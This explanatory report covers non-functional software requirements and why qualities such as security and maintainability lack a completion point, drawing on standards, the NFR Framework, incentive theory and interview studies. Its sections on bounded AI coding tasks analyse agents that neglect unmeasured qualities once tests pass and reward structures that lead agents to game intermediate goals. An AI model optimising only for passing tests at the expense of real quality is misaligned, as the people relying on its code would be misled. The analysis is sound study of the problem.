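# Non-functional requirements and the lack of a completion point for software qualities

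## What non-functional requirements are and when work counts as finished

Engineers usually sort software requirements into two groups, functional and non-functional. A functional requirement states what a system must do. For example, when a clerk asks for last month's invoices, the program must return them. A non-functional requirement concerns how well the system does its work or how its makers may build it, such as how fast the invoices arrive, who else can read them, or how much effort the next change takes. Engineers call the properties behind non-functional requirements, such as security, maintainability, usability and performance, quality attributes or simply qualities.

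The two groups of requirements differ in how easy it is to tell when the work is finished. Someone can run the program, compare its output with the expected output, and call the function finished. It is much less clear what it would mean to finish making a program secure or easy to change. Programmers have had this problem for decades, but it has become more pressing now that AI systems write a large share of new code, often in separate tasks that end when a set of tests passes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading AI system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited test of work on real software projects. When nearly every system passes, the tests no longer show which system writes better code.

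### Two kinds of requirement

In the 2007 survey *On Non-Functional Requirements*, Glinz found broad agreement that a functional requirement specifies a function or behaviour, usually in terms of inputs and outputs. He also reviewed thirteen sources for definitions of a non-functional requirement. Two of them, both engineering standards, never define the term, and the rest disagree about more than wording. They differ on whether design constraints count, whether speed is one quality among others or a separate category, and whether a non-functional requirement must apply to the whole system or can attach to a single function. Glinz defines a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system", where attributes cover performance and specific qualities such as reliability or usability.

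Glinz also showed that the boundary between functional and non-functional requirements depends on phrasing. A rule that the system shall prevent unauthorised access to customer data is non-functional. It stays non-functional if it includes a number, such as a requirement that an unauthorised person's chance of getting in be below one in 100,000. But if the rule says that the database shall open customer data only to users who have identified themselves by name and password, it describes a behaviour and is functional by most definitions, although the concern is still security. Glinz therefore proposed classifying a requirement by the concern that led someone to state it.

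*On Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering* (Chung and Leite, 2009) instead starts by treating a program as a mathematical function f that turns inputs I into outputs O, which is useful for thinking about tests. For a pocket calculator's addition, f takes two whole numbers and returns their sum. Non-functional matters then include whether the user can find the addition key, how fast the answer comes, who can see the numbers and how easily an engineer can modify the function. Chung and Leite criticize their field's "lop-sided emphasis" on functionality. They attribute it to the field's short history, the demand to get systems running quickly, and the "soft" character of qualities, which also gave rise to the term softgoal for a goal with no clear-cut criterion of success.

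Researchers and engineers often take their list of qualities from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. India adopted the 2023 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). That edition lists nine characteristics of product quality: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Functional suitability corresponds to functional requirements. Interaction capability was called "usability" in the previous edition. In a companion standard, "usability" now refers to whether people achieve their tasks effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular setting. "Usability" is still the common term, and this report uses it for both senses.

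Four of the nine matter most in what follows: security, maintainability, usability and performance. Security, maintainability and performance are included because much of the evidence concerns them. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 studies of code from large language models. Security accounted for 33.6% of that work, performance efficiency for 23.3% and maintainability for 17.2%, compared with 5.2% for reliability. Practitioners at the paper's two industry workshops instead put maintainability and readability first. They warned that generated code may speed up the growth of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. Kadam's review of 628 studies is limited to security, maintainability, performance and correctness, because characteristics such as compatibility and reliability are rarely measurable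 on a task confined to one function or one code repository. Usability has no category of its own in either review, but it is included here because it depends on people other than the programmer and so shows how far automated checks can reach.

The standard is more helpful for choosing which qualities to specify than for setting the level required of each. It defines time behaviour, a part of performance efficiency, as the capability to have response times and throughput "meet the requirements", so someone still has to write those requirements. It defines maintainability as the capability of a product to be modified by its intended maintainers "with effectiveness and efficiency", but doesn't specify how much of either is enough. One of the standard's stated uses is to identify acceptance criteria, but the people on the project have to decide what level is acceptable.

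### Acceptance tests and completion points

Acceptance criteria are the conditions that a system must satisfy before a customer or another authorised body accepts it. The glossary of *Software Testing Practice* calls them "exit criteria". An acceptance test turns such a condition into a check that a person or a program can run. The Agile Alliance defines it as a formal description of a product's behaviour, generally an example or a usage scenario, whose result is either pass or fail. Customers and developers can treat the tests as a contract under which a product that passes counts as adequate. *An agile approach to acceptance testing* applies the same rule to the user story, a short description of one feature from the user's point of view, which is finished once its tests pass.

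A completion point is the state in which work has passed an agreed check and everyone involved may treat it as finished. This definition is not limited to functions. In *More Agile Testing*, Gregory and Crispin (2014) explicitly allow acceptance tests of non-functional requirements such as performance or reliability. *Acceptance test-driven development*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), groups usability tests and tests of a system's properties separately from the customer's acceptance tests, but says they must also pass for the system to be of high quality.

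In practice, though, the scope is often narrower. According to the Agile Alliance, teams with mature habits use acceptance tests as the only formal expression of what the business requires. If those tests describe only behaviour, any quality they leave out is not formally expressed anywhere. Measurement is also a practical obstacle, as Glinz points out. People broadly agree on measuring performance in time, volume, or volume per unit of time. There is no such general agreement for other qualities, so the people on a project have to agree on how to measure a quality before they can decide how much of it they want.

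### An invoice export

An invented example makes the gap concrete. A firm sells an online bookkeeping program, and a customer asks for a button that exports invoices to a file. The user is to pick a start date and an end date, press the button and receive a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the cells that any spreadsheet program can open. The team agrees on three acceptance tests:

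1. The test database holds twenty invoices, twelve of them between the chosen dates. The file has a heading and exactly twelve rows.
2. In every row the invoice number, date, customer name and amount match the stored record, character for character.
3. If no invoice falls between the dates, the user gets a file with only the heading, and no error message.

A developer builds the export feature in an afternoon, all three tests pass, and the team closes the story. The tests are reasonable and the export does what the customer asked for, but several issues are still open.

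One is what happens when a customer chooses a malicious name. Spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so anyone who can choose their own customer name can register a formula. For instance, the formula could display a link when the firm's accountant opens the file. Clicking the link would send the contents of neighbouring cells to an outside server. The exporter still passes the second test, because it has copied the name faithfully. A common defence is to put an apostrophe in front of such a name, but an exporter that did this would fail the test because the cell would no longer match the stored record.

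The number of invoices also matters. If the code looks up each customer's name with a separate database query that takes one millisecond, the queries for twenty invoices take twenty milliseconds, which nobody notices. For a million invoices they take 1,000 seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes, and many web servers would cut the connection long before then. A version that fetches all the names in a single query could be far quicker and would produce the same file.

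Some people may also be unable to use the form. For example, the date picker might be a grid of small, unlabeled images that respond only to a mouse. A blind user, who typically works with a keyboard and a screen reader (software that reads aloud the labels of the elements on a page), could not use this grid. The tests would still pass, because they bypass the form and send dates directly to the export code.

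Finally, the firm wins a customer who bills in Swiss francs. If the developer typed the euro sign in eleven places across the heading, the totals and the rounding rule, someone now has to find them all. The change is small if the code stores a currency with every amount.

The currency problem differs from the others because no test of the exporter's output can detect it. With hindsight, the team could add tests for a hostile name, a million rows and a user without a mouse. But two versions of the exporter may return identical files for every possible input even though one takes an hour to extend and the other a week. In Chung and Leite's notation, the two versions have the same pairs of I and O but a different f.

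The export may still be good. A developer who has seen the formula trick before may have guarded against it without being asked, and then argued with a colleague about the second test. The export could have passed all three tests whether or not that happened.

### Bounded AI tasks

The same job could go to a coding agent, an AI system that completes programming tasks by reading, writing and running code over many steps. The agent gets the three tests, access to one repository, an hour of computing time and an instruction to stop when the tests pass. This is a bounded AI task, meaning it has limited scope, time and resources and a condition for stopping.

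The idea of advanced AI as a supplier of bounded tasks comes from a debate about safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translation or engineering design, together with the service of developing new ones, rather than as a single agent with far-reaching goals of its own. He wrote that services are typically optimised to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Elsewhere he says that an ordinary objective in systems development has a limited purpose, a limited scope of action, an allocation of resources and a set of permissible side-effects. He adds that tasks are bounded in duration as well as scope, and that a system must complete them without undue cost or delay.

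Drexler sees the bounds as a source of safety. If an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, then remote effects, long-term effects and nearby consequences outside the task add no value to it, so the system does not optimise for them. That is reassuring when it keeps an AI system from gathering resources for some grand plan, but less so when it gives the system no reason to reduce the week of work that somebody will later spend adding a second currency.

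On Drexler's account, however, bounded services can still do careful work. The objective in his translation example gives weight to quality as well as efficiency. He wants objectives to penalise unintended effects that matter to people, and he proposes using machine learning to build models of human approval from large bodies of text, which would help supply constraints. He also lists monitoring a service's quality and upgrading the service as separate tasks with their own bounds. He argues that a task can be well focused without a formal specification, since nobody has formally defined sentence translation and its scope is implicit in the training data, the objective and the limits on resources. Similarly, a coding agent whose training data include a great deal of careful programming might neutralise a hostile customer name without being told to.

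A check on whether a task is finished can cover only what the completion condition mentions. The argument from bounds therefore doesn't settle what happens to other qualities. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one quality to another. When Kadam tested thirteen current models on the same benchmarks, the maintainability and security of their code rose with general capability, but its efficiency did not.

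### Unrequested, vague or undelivered

When a quality turns out to be missing, it matters what anyone had asked for. The hostile customer name can go uncaught in three situations.

Security may not have been part of the request. In that case the export met every stated requirement, and the fault lies with either the request or a developer who should have known better. There is some basis for blaming the developer, because even functional suitability, under ISO/IEC 25010, covers "stated and implied needs". A bookkeeper who asks for an export presumably needs one that doesn't expose the accountant to an attack.

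Or the customer may have asked for the export to be secure. Glinz classes such wording as qualitative and notes that it cannot be verified directly. People can judge the system once it is in use, try out a prototype, or derive something more measurable from the goal. Until they do, customer and developer can disagree in good faith about whether the work is finished.

The request may also have been an exact rule that no customer name in the file can begin with an equals, plus, minus or at sign, the characters that usually start a formula. A short script can check this rule, and an export that breaks it is defective in the ordinary sense.

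These situations call for different remedies, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others. An experiment in which nobody mentioned security can show what an AI system does by default, but not what it would have done if asked. In Kadam's re-evaluation of ten techniques, instructions to write high-quality code, given in a single call to the model, increased the number of issues reported by a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) and left the code's complexity almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues, who had three models write fixes for real software issues, likewise found that prompts were an unstable way to improve qualities. Both results look like cases where quality was requested but not delivered. Some of the shortfall may still come from vague requests, because a general instruction to write good code does not specify the issues that an analyser counts.

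A system can meet an exactly worded requirement and still lack the quality the requirement was meant to ensure. A database can fully meet Glinz's rule about names and passwords and still let a stranger with a stolen password see customer data. The rule about leading characters is far easier to check than "secure", but it covers only one kind of attack.

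## Why security, maintainability, usability and performance have no natural end

The rule about leading characters has a completion point because its wording lists everything a checker has to look at. The terms "secure", "easy to change", "easy to use" and "fast" come with no such list. What prevents completion differs for each quality, so a remedy that works for one may not help with another.

### Every input and every attacker

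Calling the invoice exporter secure means claiming that no input lets any attacker do harm. Testers can disprove this with one successful attack, but they can't prove it by testing because there are too many inputs to try. If a customer name can have fifty characters from a set of a hundred, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible fifty-character names, and a tester who tried a billion a second would never cover a noticeable fraction of them.

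Testers of ordinary functions face just as many possible inputs as security testers do, but they can rely on samples because ordinary users don't search for the input that fails. If one name in a billion breaks the export, the firm will probably never have a customer with that name, but an attacker will enter it on purpose.

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but it covers only what its model of the program and the attacker includes. A proof that the exporter never writes a cell beginning with a formula character would not cover a spreadsheet feature that appeared later. People keep finding new kinds of attack, so unchanged code can go from safe to unsafe.

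*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes precise a further difficulty with some security policies. It models a run of a program as a trace, the sequence of states the program passes through, and a system as the set of all the runs it can produce. Many rules apply to each run separately. Access control, for example, requires every operation to fit the rights of whoever requested it, so a single run containing a forbidden operation shows that the system breaks the rule.

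Noninterference, by contrast, is an information-flow policy under which commands from users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Suppose the bookkeeping program numbers all invoices in one series, and a manager enters two confidential invoices that clerks may not see. A clerk exports the month and gets invoices 101, 102 and 105. The clerk is allowed to read every row, and the gap could have an innocent cause, such as two deleted drafts. But without the confidential invoices, the clerk's file would have listed 101, 102 and 103. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the manager's actions changed what the clerk saw.

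Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of policy a hyperproperty, which they define as a set of sets of runs. It allows or forbids whole systems. No single run can show that a system violates noninterference, because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce.

For some hyperproperties, two runs are enough to reveal a violation. Observational determinism requires a system to look deterministic to a user with low clearance, so it is violated if two runs start out the same for that user and then look different. Testers can check for this by running the exporter twice with the same public data but different secrets and comparing the files. Engineers can also combine a program with a renamed copy of itself and apply ordinary single-run methods to the result. Even a program proved to satisfy the version of observational determinism that Clarkson and Schneider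 formalise can still leak a secret through whether it finishes.

For other policies, no finite set of runs is enough to show a violation. Generalised noninterference applies to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. It requires that, for any two possible runs, the system can also produce a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. If testers haven't seen the third run, it may still appear later, so their observations never refute the policy.

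Clarkson and Schneider also show that a harmless-looking change can break such a policy. A system might output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An engineer then simplifies the system to always output the secret bit. Every remaining run was possible before, so any rule about single runs that held before still holds, but the system now reveals the secret.

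### Changes that nobody has requested yet

Maintainability is about work that lies in the future. One way to write it down is as the expected cost of later changes:

M = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p is the probability that someone will want a particular change during the program's life, and c is the cost of making it. A lower M means a more maintainable program.

Suppose the exporter with stored currencies takes three hours longer to build than the one with typed euro signs. Adding a second currency would take forty hours with typed signs and one hour with stored currencies. Adding a tax column, which is 80% likely, would take two hours with typed signs and three with stored currencies, because stored currencies make each column slightly more complicated. If the chance of needing a second currency is 50%, the expected time for changes is 21.6 hours with typed signs and 2.9 hours with stored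 currencies, or 5.9 including the extra building time. If the chance is 5%, the expected time is 3.6 hours with typed signs and about 5.5 with stored currencies, again including the extra building time. The break-even chance is a little under 10%.

Nobody knows that chance on the day of delivery, because it depends on future customers, tax law and what competitors do. Nobody can list every possible change either, because some will come from technology or regulations that don't exist yet. The time a change would take is just as uncertain. The forty hours might be ten if the original developer is still around, or a hundred if other people have built on the exporter by then. A coding agent might reduce either figure to minutes.

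Waiting does not fully resolve this. When the firm adds Swiss francs, it learns how much work the change takes in the version it has, but it still can't compare that with the version it didn't build. Each change also alters the code that the next one builds on, so the simple sum is already an idealisation.

The calculation also shows why "as maintainable as possible" is a poor target. A developer who prepares for every conceivable change will spend a lot of time on flexibility that nobody uses. The sensible amount of preparation depends on how likely each change is, which nobody knows.

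Customers have difficulty evaluating non-functional requirements before delivery, so designers need predictors of quality (Easterbrook, *Requirements Modeling III*, lecture slides, 2005). For example, the number of calls between procedures may predict complexity. A team can finish reducing that number below some limit, but it can still only forecast whether the next change will be easy.

### Workloads and users

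Anyone can time a program, but its performance depends on the workload as well as the code. The exporter's separate name lookups take a millisecond per invoice. Suppose the single query that could replace them takes fifty milliseconds to prepare and then a hundredth of a millisecond per invoice. The query is faster only above about fifty invoices. The team therefore can't tell which version performs better without knowing how many invoices its customers have, and that number changes as the firm grows.

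Software can also usually be made faster. Engineers seldom know the minimum time a task requires, so they can't tell how close they are to it. At some point, saving another millisecond stops mattering, but that point differs between a person waiting at a screen and a program that calls the exporter a thousand times an hour.

Service agreements often limit mean response time, but Clarkson and Schneider show that a limit on the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty that no finite set of observations can refute. Suppose the limit is one second and the first ten requests take three seconds each. Forty more requests at half a second each bring the mean down to one second. By contrast, a single slow response is enough to violate a cap on every response. People who write agreements usually avoid this problem by fixing a period, such as a month, but then someone has to choose the period and the load.

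Usability also depends on users. Easterbrook describes quality as a relationship between software and the domain where it is used, and says it will differ between environments. A form that explains each step helps a shop owner who exports invoices once a year but slows down an accountant who exports them forty times a day. Whether it is more usable than a bare form depends on which user the firm wants to serve, for which task and on which device. So there may be no single ranking of the two forms, let alone a top score that would mark the work as finished.

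The team can generate a million artificial invoices in an afternoon to test how the exporter will handle next year's load, but it has no comparable way to simulate next year's users to test usability.

### Softgoals and satisficing

People ship software once they decide that it is secure enough and fast enough, and researchers in requirements engineering have tried to make that decision explicit. In the 1990s, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung, Brian Nixon and Eric Yu developed the NFR (non-functional requirements) Framework. They treat each quality as a softgoal and ask whether a design satisfices it. They took the word from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for finding solutions that are good enough even if not optimal.

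*The NFR Framework in Action*, a book chapter, demonstrates the method on a credit card system. The developer draws a graph with broad softgoals such as "secure accounts" at the top, then splits them into narrower ones. Account security needs integrity, confidentiality and availability, so the developer marks these three as an AND group. The developer splits performance into response time and storage space.

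A programmer still cannot implement a softgoal such as confidentiality directly, so the developer next adds operationalisations, the framework's term for techniques that can be implemented. The options for authenticating users are a PIN, a signature comparison or an additional form of identification. These form an OR group, which means that any one of them is enough.

The developer then marks how techniques affect softgoals elsewhere in the graph. An uncompressed data format improves response time but takes up more space. Additional identification helps with authentication but makes the system less user-friendly. Catalogues of known side-effects help the developer notice such links. In the credit card example, nobody had listed user-friendliness at the start, and it enters the graph this way. The developer can also attach claims, which are recorded arguments for a decision.

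Finally, the developer labels each technique "satisficed" if accepted or "denied" if rejected, and works upwards. A helping link passes the label to the parent, while a hurting link reverses it, so an accepted technique counts towards denying the softgoal it hurts. In an AND group the parent needs every child to be satisficed, and in an OR group one is enough. A University of Toronto guide to such graphs states this rule as taking the minimum of the children's labels for AND and the maximum for OR. When a softgoal receives contradictory labels, the developer decides.

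For example, a small graph for the invoice exporter has "secure export" and "short response time" side by side at the top. Secure export needs both confidentiality and integrity. The developer considers three techniques, including encryption, which the framework's catalogue lists as a method for confidentiality.

| Technique | Confidentiality | Integrity | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the file | helps | no effect | hurts |
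| Add a digital signature | no effect | helps | no effect |
| Fetch all names in one query | no effect | no effect | helps |

Suppose the developer accepts all three techniques. Encryption satisfices confidentiality and the signature satisfices integrity, so "secure export" is satisficed under the AND rule. Response time gets two conflicting labels, "satisficed" from the single query and "denied" from encryption. The developer might record the claim that encrypting even the largest file takes a fifth of a second, and label response time "satisficed" on that basis. If the developer rejects encryption instead, the conflict disappears, but confidentiality is denied, and so is "secure export".

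The graph makes the trade-off visible and records who accepted it and why. It doesn't supply a completion point, because the crucial label came from the developer's opinion about a fifth of a second. The framework is designed to keep the developer in control, so the developer can override any label at any time. In the framework's credit card example, the developer settles a conflict over response time by claiming that optimised access checks "will not hurt response time much". Even then, the labels for security and performance as a whole remain open.

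Critics have questioned whether the labels carry enough information. *Scope Management of Non-Functional Requirements*, by Kassab, Daneva and Ormandjieva, calls the fuzzy definition of satisficing a major drawback and would add "hardgoals" with agreed thresholds. Van Lamsweerde gives a more detailed critique in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, where he traces labels through the graph for a meeting scheduler. Under his more cautious rules, a helping link from one satisficed child among several gives only inconclusive support. The system could find out when people are free by emailing them or by reading their electronic diaries, and these two quite different options both lead to "undetermined" at the top of the graph. He objects that labels soon become inconclusive on the way up, that they have no clear meaning in terms of what the system does, and that the method gives every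 softgoal at the bottom the same importance. Under his rules, response time in the exporter graph would probably be undetermined too.

Van Lamsweerde also points out that a non-functional goal need not be soft. A goal of never disclosing sensitive information has a clear-cut meaning, because the information either gets out or it doesn't. This seems right, and it separates two problems that the word "softgoal" tends to merge. Confidentiality can be defined exactly, and the difficulty is confirming that a system meets the definition. With usability and maintainability, people first have to agree on how much is enough.

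### When pay depends on one task out of two

A softgoal graph shows that encryption and speed compete, but the developer can still favour either one. Economists have a theory of which competing goal tends to be neglected. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent, such as an employee, for work that has several parts. The paper introduces the problem with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, where the worry is that teachers will drop whatever the tests leave out.

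In the basic version of the model, the agent divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort, only measures of the results. These measures contain random error, and some tasks may have none. Pay is a fixed amount plus a rate for each measured result. The agent dislikes risk and bears a personal cost that depends on the effort spent on all the tasks together. The employer sets the rates knowing that the agent will then divide effort in whatever way is best for the agent.

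In an invented example, a developer splits the week between features, which the firm can measure by counting passed tests, and security, which it can't measure. The developer is content to work forty hours on a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. Working T hours, when T is above forty, causes the developer discomfort equivalent to (T − 40)²/2 dollars. With t₁ hours on features and t₂ on security, the work is worth 100√(t₁t₂) dollars to the firm, so it is worthless if either gets no time. On a fixed salary, the developer spends twenty hours on each, as asked, and the firm gets $2,000 of value.

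Now the firm adds a bonus of $10 for each hour's worth of finished features. Every hour spent on security now costs the developer $10 in lost bonus, so the developer stops doing it. The developer also works longer, stopping at fifty hours, when one more hour would cause $10 of discomfort. The firm pays $500 in bonuses for fifty hours of features with no security, which are worth nothing to it. A bonus of one cent an hour would also have ended all the security work.

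The best contract in this example has no bonus, although the firm can measure features perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the same kind of result, and can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and their employees respond strongly to incentive pay.

The extreme outcome comes from the assumption that an hour on one task fully displaces an hour on the other. More generally, if the employer can measure one task and not the other, the model gives this best rate of pay for the measured task:

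α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of effort rises, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Greater risk aversion (r) or a noisier measure (σ²) increases the denominator, which lowers the rate further.

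If the measure is accurate, the denominator is 1, and the rate is the value gained minus the value displaced. Suppose another hour of features is worth $60 and another hour of security $40. If the two don't compete, the firm should pay the full $60. If each hour of features displaces half an hour of security, it should pay $40, and if it displaces a whole hour, $20. If security is worth $80 an hour and the displacement is complete, the rate is negative, and the firm would do best to discourage work on features. The displacement ratio can also be negative. A developer who studies the code closely to get the features right may find it easier to handle hostile customer names. In that case, paying for features also promotes security.

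The model predicts that unmeasured qualities suffer when they compete with the measured work for the same effort, not in every case. A fixed salary works in the example only because the developer is willing to do security work without a reward.

### Optimising an objective with parts missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a similar conclusion using a model that doesn't involve pay or effort. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and an AI agent receives an objective that includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but all of them draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The agent changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as possible.

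Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because they are easier to measure. As the system optimises, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

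The same arithmetic works for software if the four attributes are functions, speed, security and maintainability, and the objective includes only the first two. A balanced program scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. After optimising for a while, an agent might reach 7, 7, 1 and 1. The squares of these scores still add up to 100, but the total falls to 16. If scores can't go below zero, the agent finishes at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The last step adds 0.14 to the objective and takes 1 each from security and maintainability.

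Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the optimisation process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could trade some of it for more of an attribute in the objective. They note that this lowest value might be tolerable, and a second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is bad. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of value, however low, there is then a floor low enough that optimisation ends below that level. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it omits at least one. For speed, the floor might be an export button so slow that nobody uses it. For security, it might be the loss of every customer's records.

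They also examine two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that gains in the objective become real gains, but the agent would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for a person to check in at intervals and change the objective or switch the agent off. If the agent wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast between checks, the person can secure an improvement by putting into the objective whichever attributes currently matter most relative to their cost in resources. With usability and performance at 7 and security and maintainability at 1, those are security and maintainability. But the person must be able to see that maintainability has dropped to 1, which is hard before anyone has tried to change the program.

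An objective can also mislead when it includes the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a reward of M for reaching the final goal and M/20 for being at an intermediate stage. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to many steps in a state with little reward. If M is 1,000 and the agent spends 1,000 steps in that state, pursuing the final goal earns roughly 1 per step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns 50, so the agent stays there. The example is constructed to give this result, but a trainer who rewards passing tests for its own sake takes a similar risk, because passing tests is also a stage on the way to useful software.

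### Whether these models fit an AI agent

The developer in the pay example neglected security because time was limited and the bonus made features more attractive. A coding agent doesn't get tired or need time off. It also receives no wage, so the parts of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model that deal with salaries and risk have no obvious counterpart.

A limit on total effort can cause displacement even in an agent that doesn't dislike work. Suppose the invoice agent from earlier has an hour of computing time. If getting the tests to pass takes the whole hour, any minute spent on hostile names puts the tests at risk. If the tests pass after twenty minutes, the agent can spend the remaining time on hostile names without that risk. People who train models can also give them something close to a dislike of work by rewarding shorter solutions.

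Both models probably describe training better than they describe a single task. During training, rewards gradually change how an AI system behaves, and if they depend only on passing tests, they don't protect anything else. But any careful habits the system has picked up from human code could have the same effect as the salaried developer's willingness to do security work unpaid. Neither model covers how well such habits survive further training.

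Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume an objective that keeps rising with each attribute it includes. With three acceptance tests, the score stops rising once all three pass, and the agent then gains nothing by making the code worse. In that case the theorems don't predict that maintainability will fall to its minimum, and the outcome depends on the agent's habits. An instruction to make the export as fast as possible fits the assumption much better, because more speed is nearly always possible and the agent can keep giving up readability to get it. The theorems also assume optimisation without a time limit. In the recommender example, total value rose before it fell, so a bounded AI task might end during the rise.

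The models also assume that the agent already makes full use of its resources, or eventually will. A real program can often be made more secure without getting worse at anything else, by fixing a problem nobody had thought of before. A more capable agent may do better on several qualities at once, which would fit Kadam's finding that security and maintainability improved with general capability, though efficiency did not.

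Theory alone can't establish how large the neglect is or how often it happens. The dollar values and scores above are invented, and neither model shows whether an hour of feature work displaces a whole hour of security work or three minutes of it. The theorems apply when certain conditions hold, but they don't establish how many real programming tasks meet those conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their remedies raise value above its starting level and, in the best case, to the maximum, but they have no figures for actual systems.

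If the models are right, neglect should be worse when time is short, and worse under a score without a ceiling than under a fixed set of tests. It should also shrink when the agent is scored on the quality in question. A researcher could check these predictions by giving the same agent the same task under different time limits and scoring rules. If an agent with forty minutes to spare leaves the hostile customer name in the file just as often as one with no time left, competition for effort is not the explanation, and the agent more likely never considered the problem.

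## How organisations specify qualities, from documents and interviews

Both models of neglect start from a measure or an objective that leaves something out. Researchers have interviewed practitioners and read their documents to find out whether organisations do leave qualities out of what they write down and check. A common claim in the field is that qualities are chronically under-specified. The interviews mostly support this, but the documents suggest that it is truer of some qualities than of others.

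### Who sets the requirements and who checks them

For *The Bad Conscience of Requirements Engineering* (2003), Borg and colleagues interviewed fourteen people, seven at each of two Swedish organisations. Their research group's page at Linköping University, *RISE-REQCOMP subproject*, identifies the organisations as the telecoms company Ericsson and the national weather institute. For *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice* (2011), Berntsson Svensson, Gorschek and colleagues interviewed a product manager and a project leader from the same project at each of eleven companies in Sweden that make embedded systems (software built into devices). For *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice* (2012), Ameller, Ayala and colleagues interviewed thirteen software architects, the people who make the main design and technology decisions, at twelve organisations in Spain. Each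 architect answered questions about one project.

In ten of the thirteen Spanish projects, the architect alone decided what the quality requirements were. One architect recalled a client who never said that pages had to load within two seconds, but complained about it afterwards. Clients took the lead in only three projects, all outsourced. Nine of the architects wrote down none of the quality requirements, and two of the other four recorded only the initial ones. The architects also said they could never regard the requirements as complete, even after development ended, because they kept extending and renegotiating them.

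At one of the two organisations in the 2003 study, requirements seldom came directly from end users, while at the other, most requirements, including those about qualities, came from customers and end users. Linköping University describes the general practice as handling qualities implicitly, for example by training staff, or attaching them to a functional requirement. Borg's 2004 thesis, *Contributions to management and validation of non-functional requirements*, concludes that the organisations considered too few non-functional requirements and worded them vaguely. It also concludes that power structures within an organisation strongly influence the quality of its software.

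Berntsson Svensson and colleagues focused on the people who select and prioritise requirements rather than those who draft them. Nine of the companies could estimate what share of the requirements in a typical project concerned qualities, and their estimates ranged from about 5% to 20%. Several interviewees said that people take qualities for granted and so don't actively look for them.

Few of these requirements had numbers attached. Only two of the thirteen Spanish architects quantified any. Of the 22 people at the Swedish companies, eight said that their project always quantified its quality requirements, twelve said sometimes and two said never. These answers are not fully reliable, because in seven of the eleven companies the product manager and the project leader disagreed about the same project. At one company the product manager said "never" and the project leader said "always". An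 earlier pilot by some of the same researchers, with ten interviews at five companies, listed three main difficulties: getting qualities into projects that put functions first, making them testable, and knowing when a quality is good enough, which is how practitioners experience the lack of a completion point.

Companies also drop quality requirements they have already accepted. The Swedish interviewees estimated that, on average, 19% were dropped before release. This figure is also rough, since at one company the manager estimated 60% and the project leader 3%. The main reasons were poor cost estimates, lack of resources and the higher priority of functions. One project leader explained that "if we remove [quality requirements] we can deliver on time". The poor estimates are understandable, because a performance requirement can affect almost every function in a product, yet the companies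 estimated its cost as if it were a single feature.

The qualities that the companies dropped depended on their customers. Firms selling to other businesses more often dropped qualities that customers can't see, such as maintainability and testability. Firms selling to consumers more often dropped performance requirements, because they had trouble estimating them. The first pattern is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict if customers reward only what they can observe. Companies that dropped some qualities could still consider qualities important. Interviewees ranked usability first and performance second, and several said that an unusable product would never sell.

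There is less evidence on checking, and it comes mainly from Spain. Eleven of the thirteen architects claimed that their project had met all its non-functional requirements by the end. Only eight described any check, and each of them had checked between one and three qualities. None mentioned checking security. Eight may be an overcount, because one of them had checked only accuracy, a category in which another architect included ordinary testing for bugs. One architect said there were no checks at all: "We wait for the client to complain." By contrast, an architect in aerospace used statistical analysis and simulation to check reliability.

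According to Ameller and colleagues' summary of the 2003 study, the two organisations usually tested characteristics of the system itself properly but often tested usability poorly. Requirements without measurable wording were slow or even impossible to test. These are general patterns without counts. The study at eleven companies wasn't designed to count checks either, although one company gave late testing as a reason for dropping quality requirements.

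### How general the interview findings are

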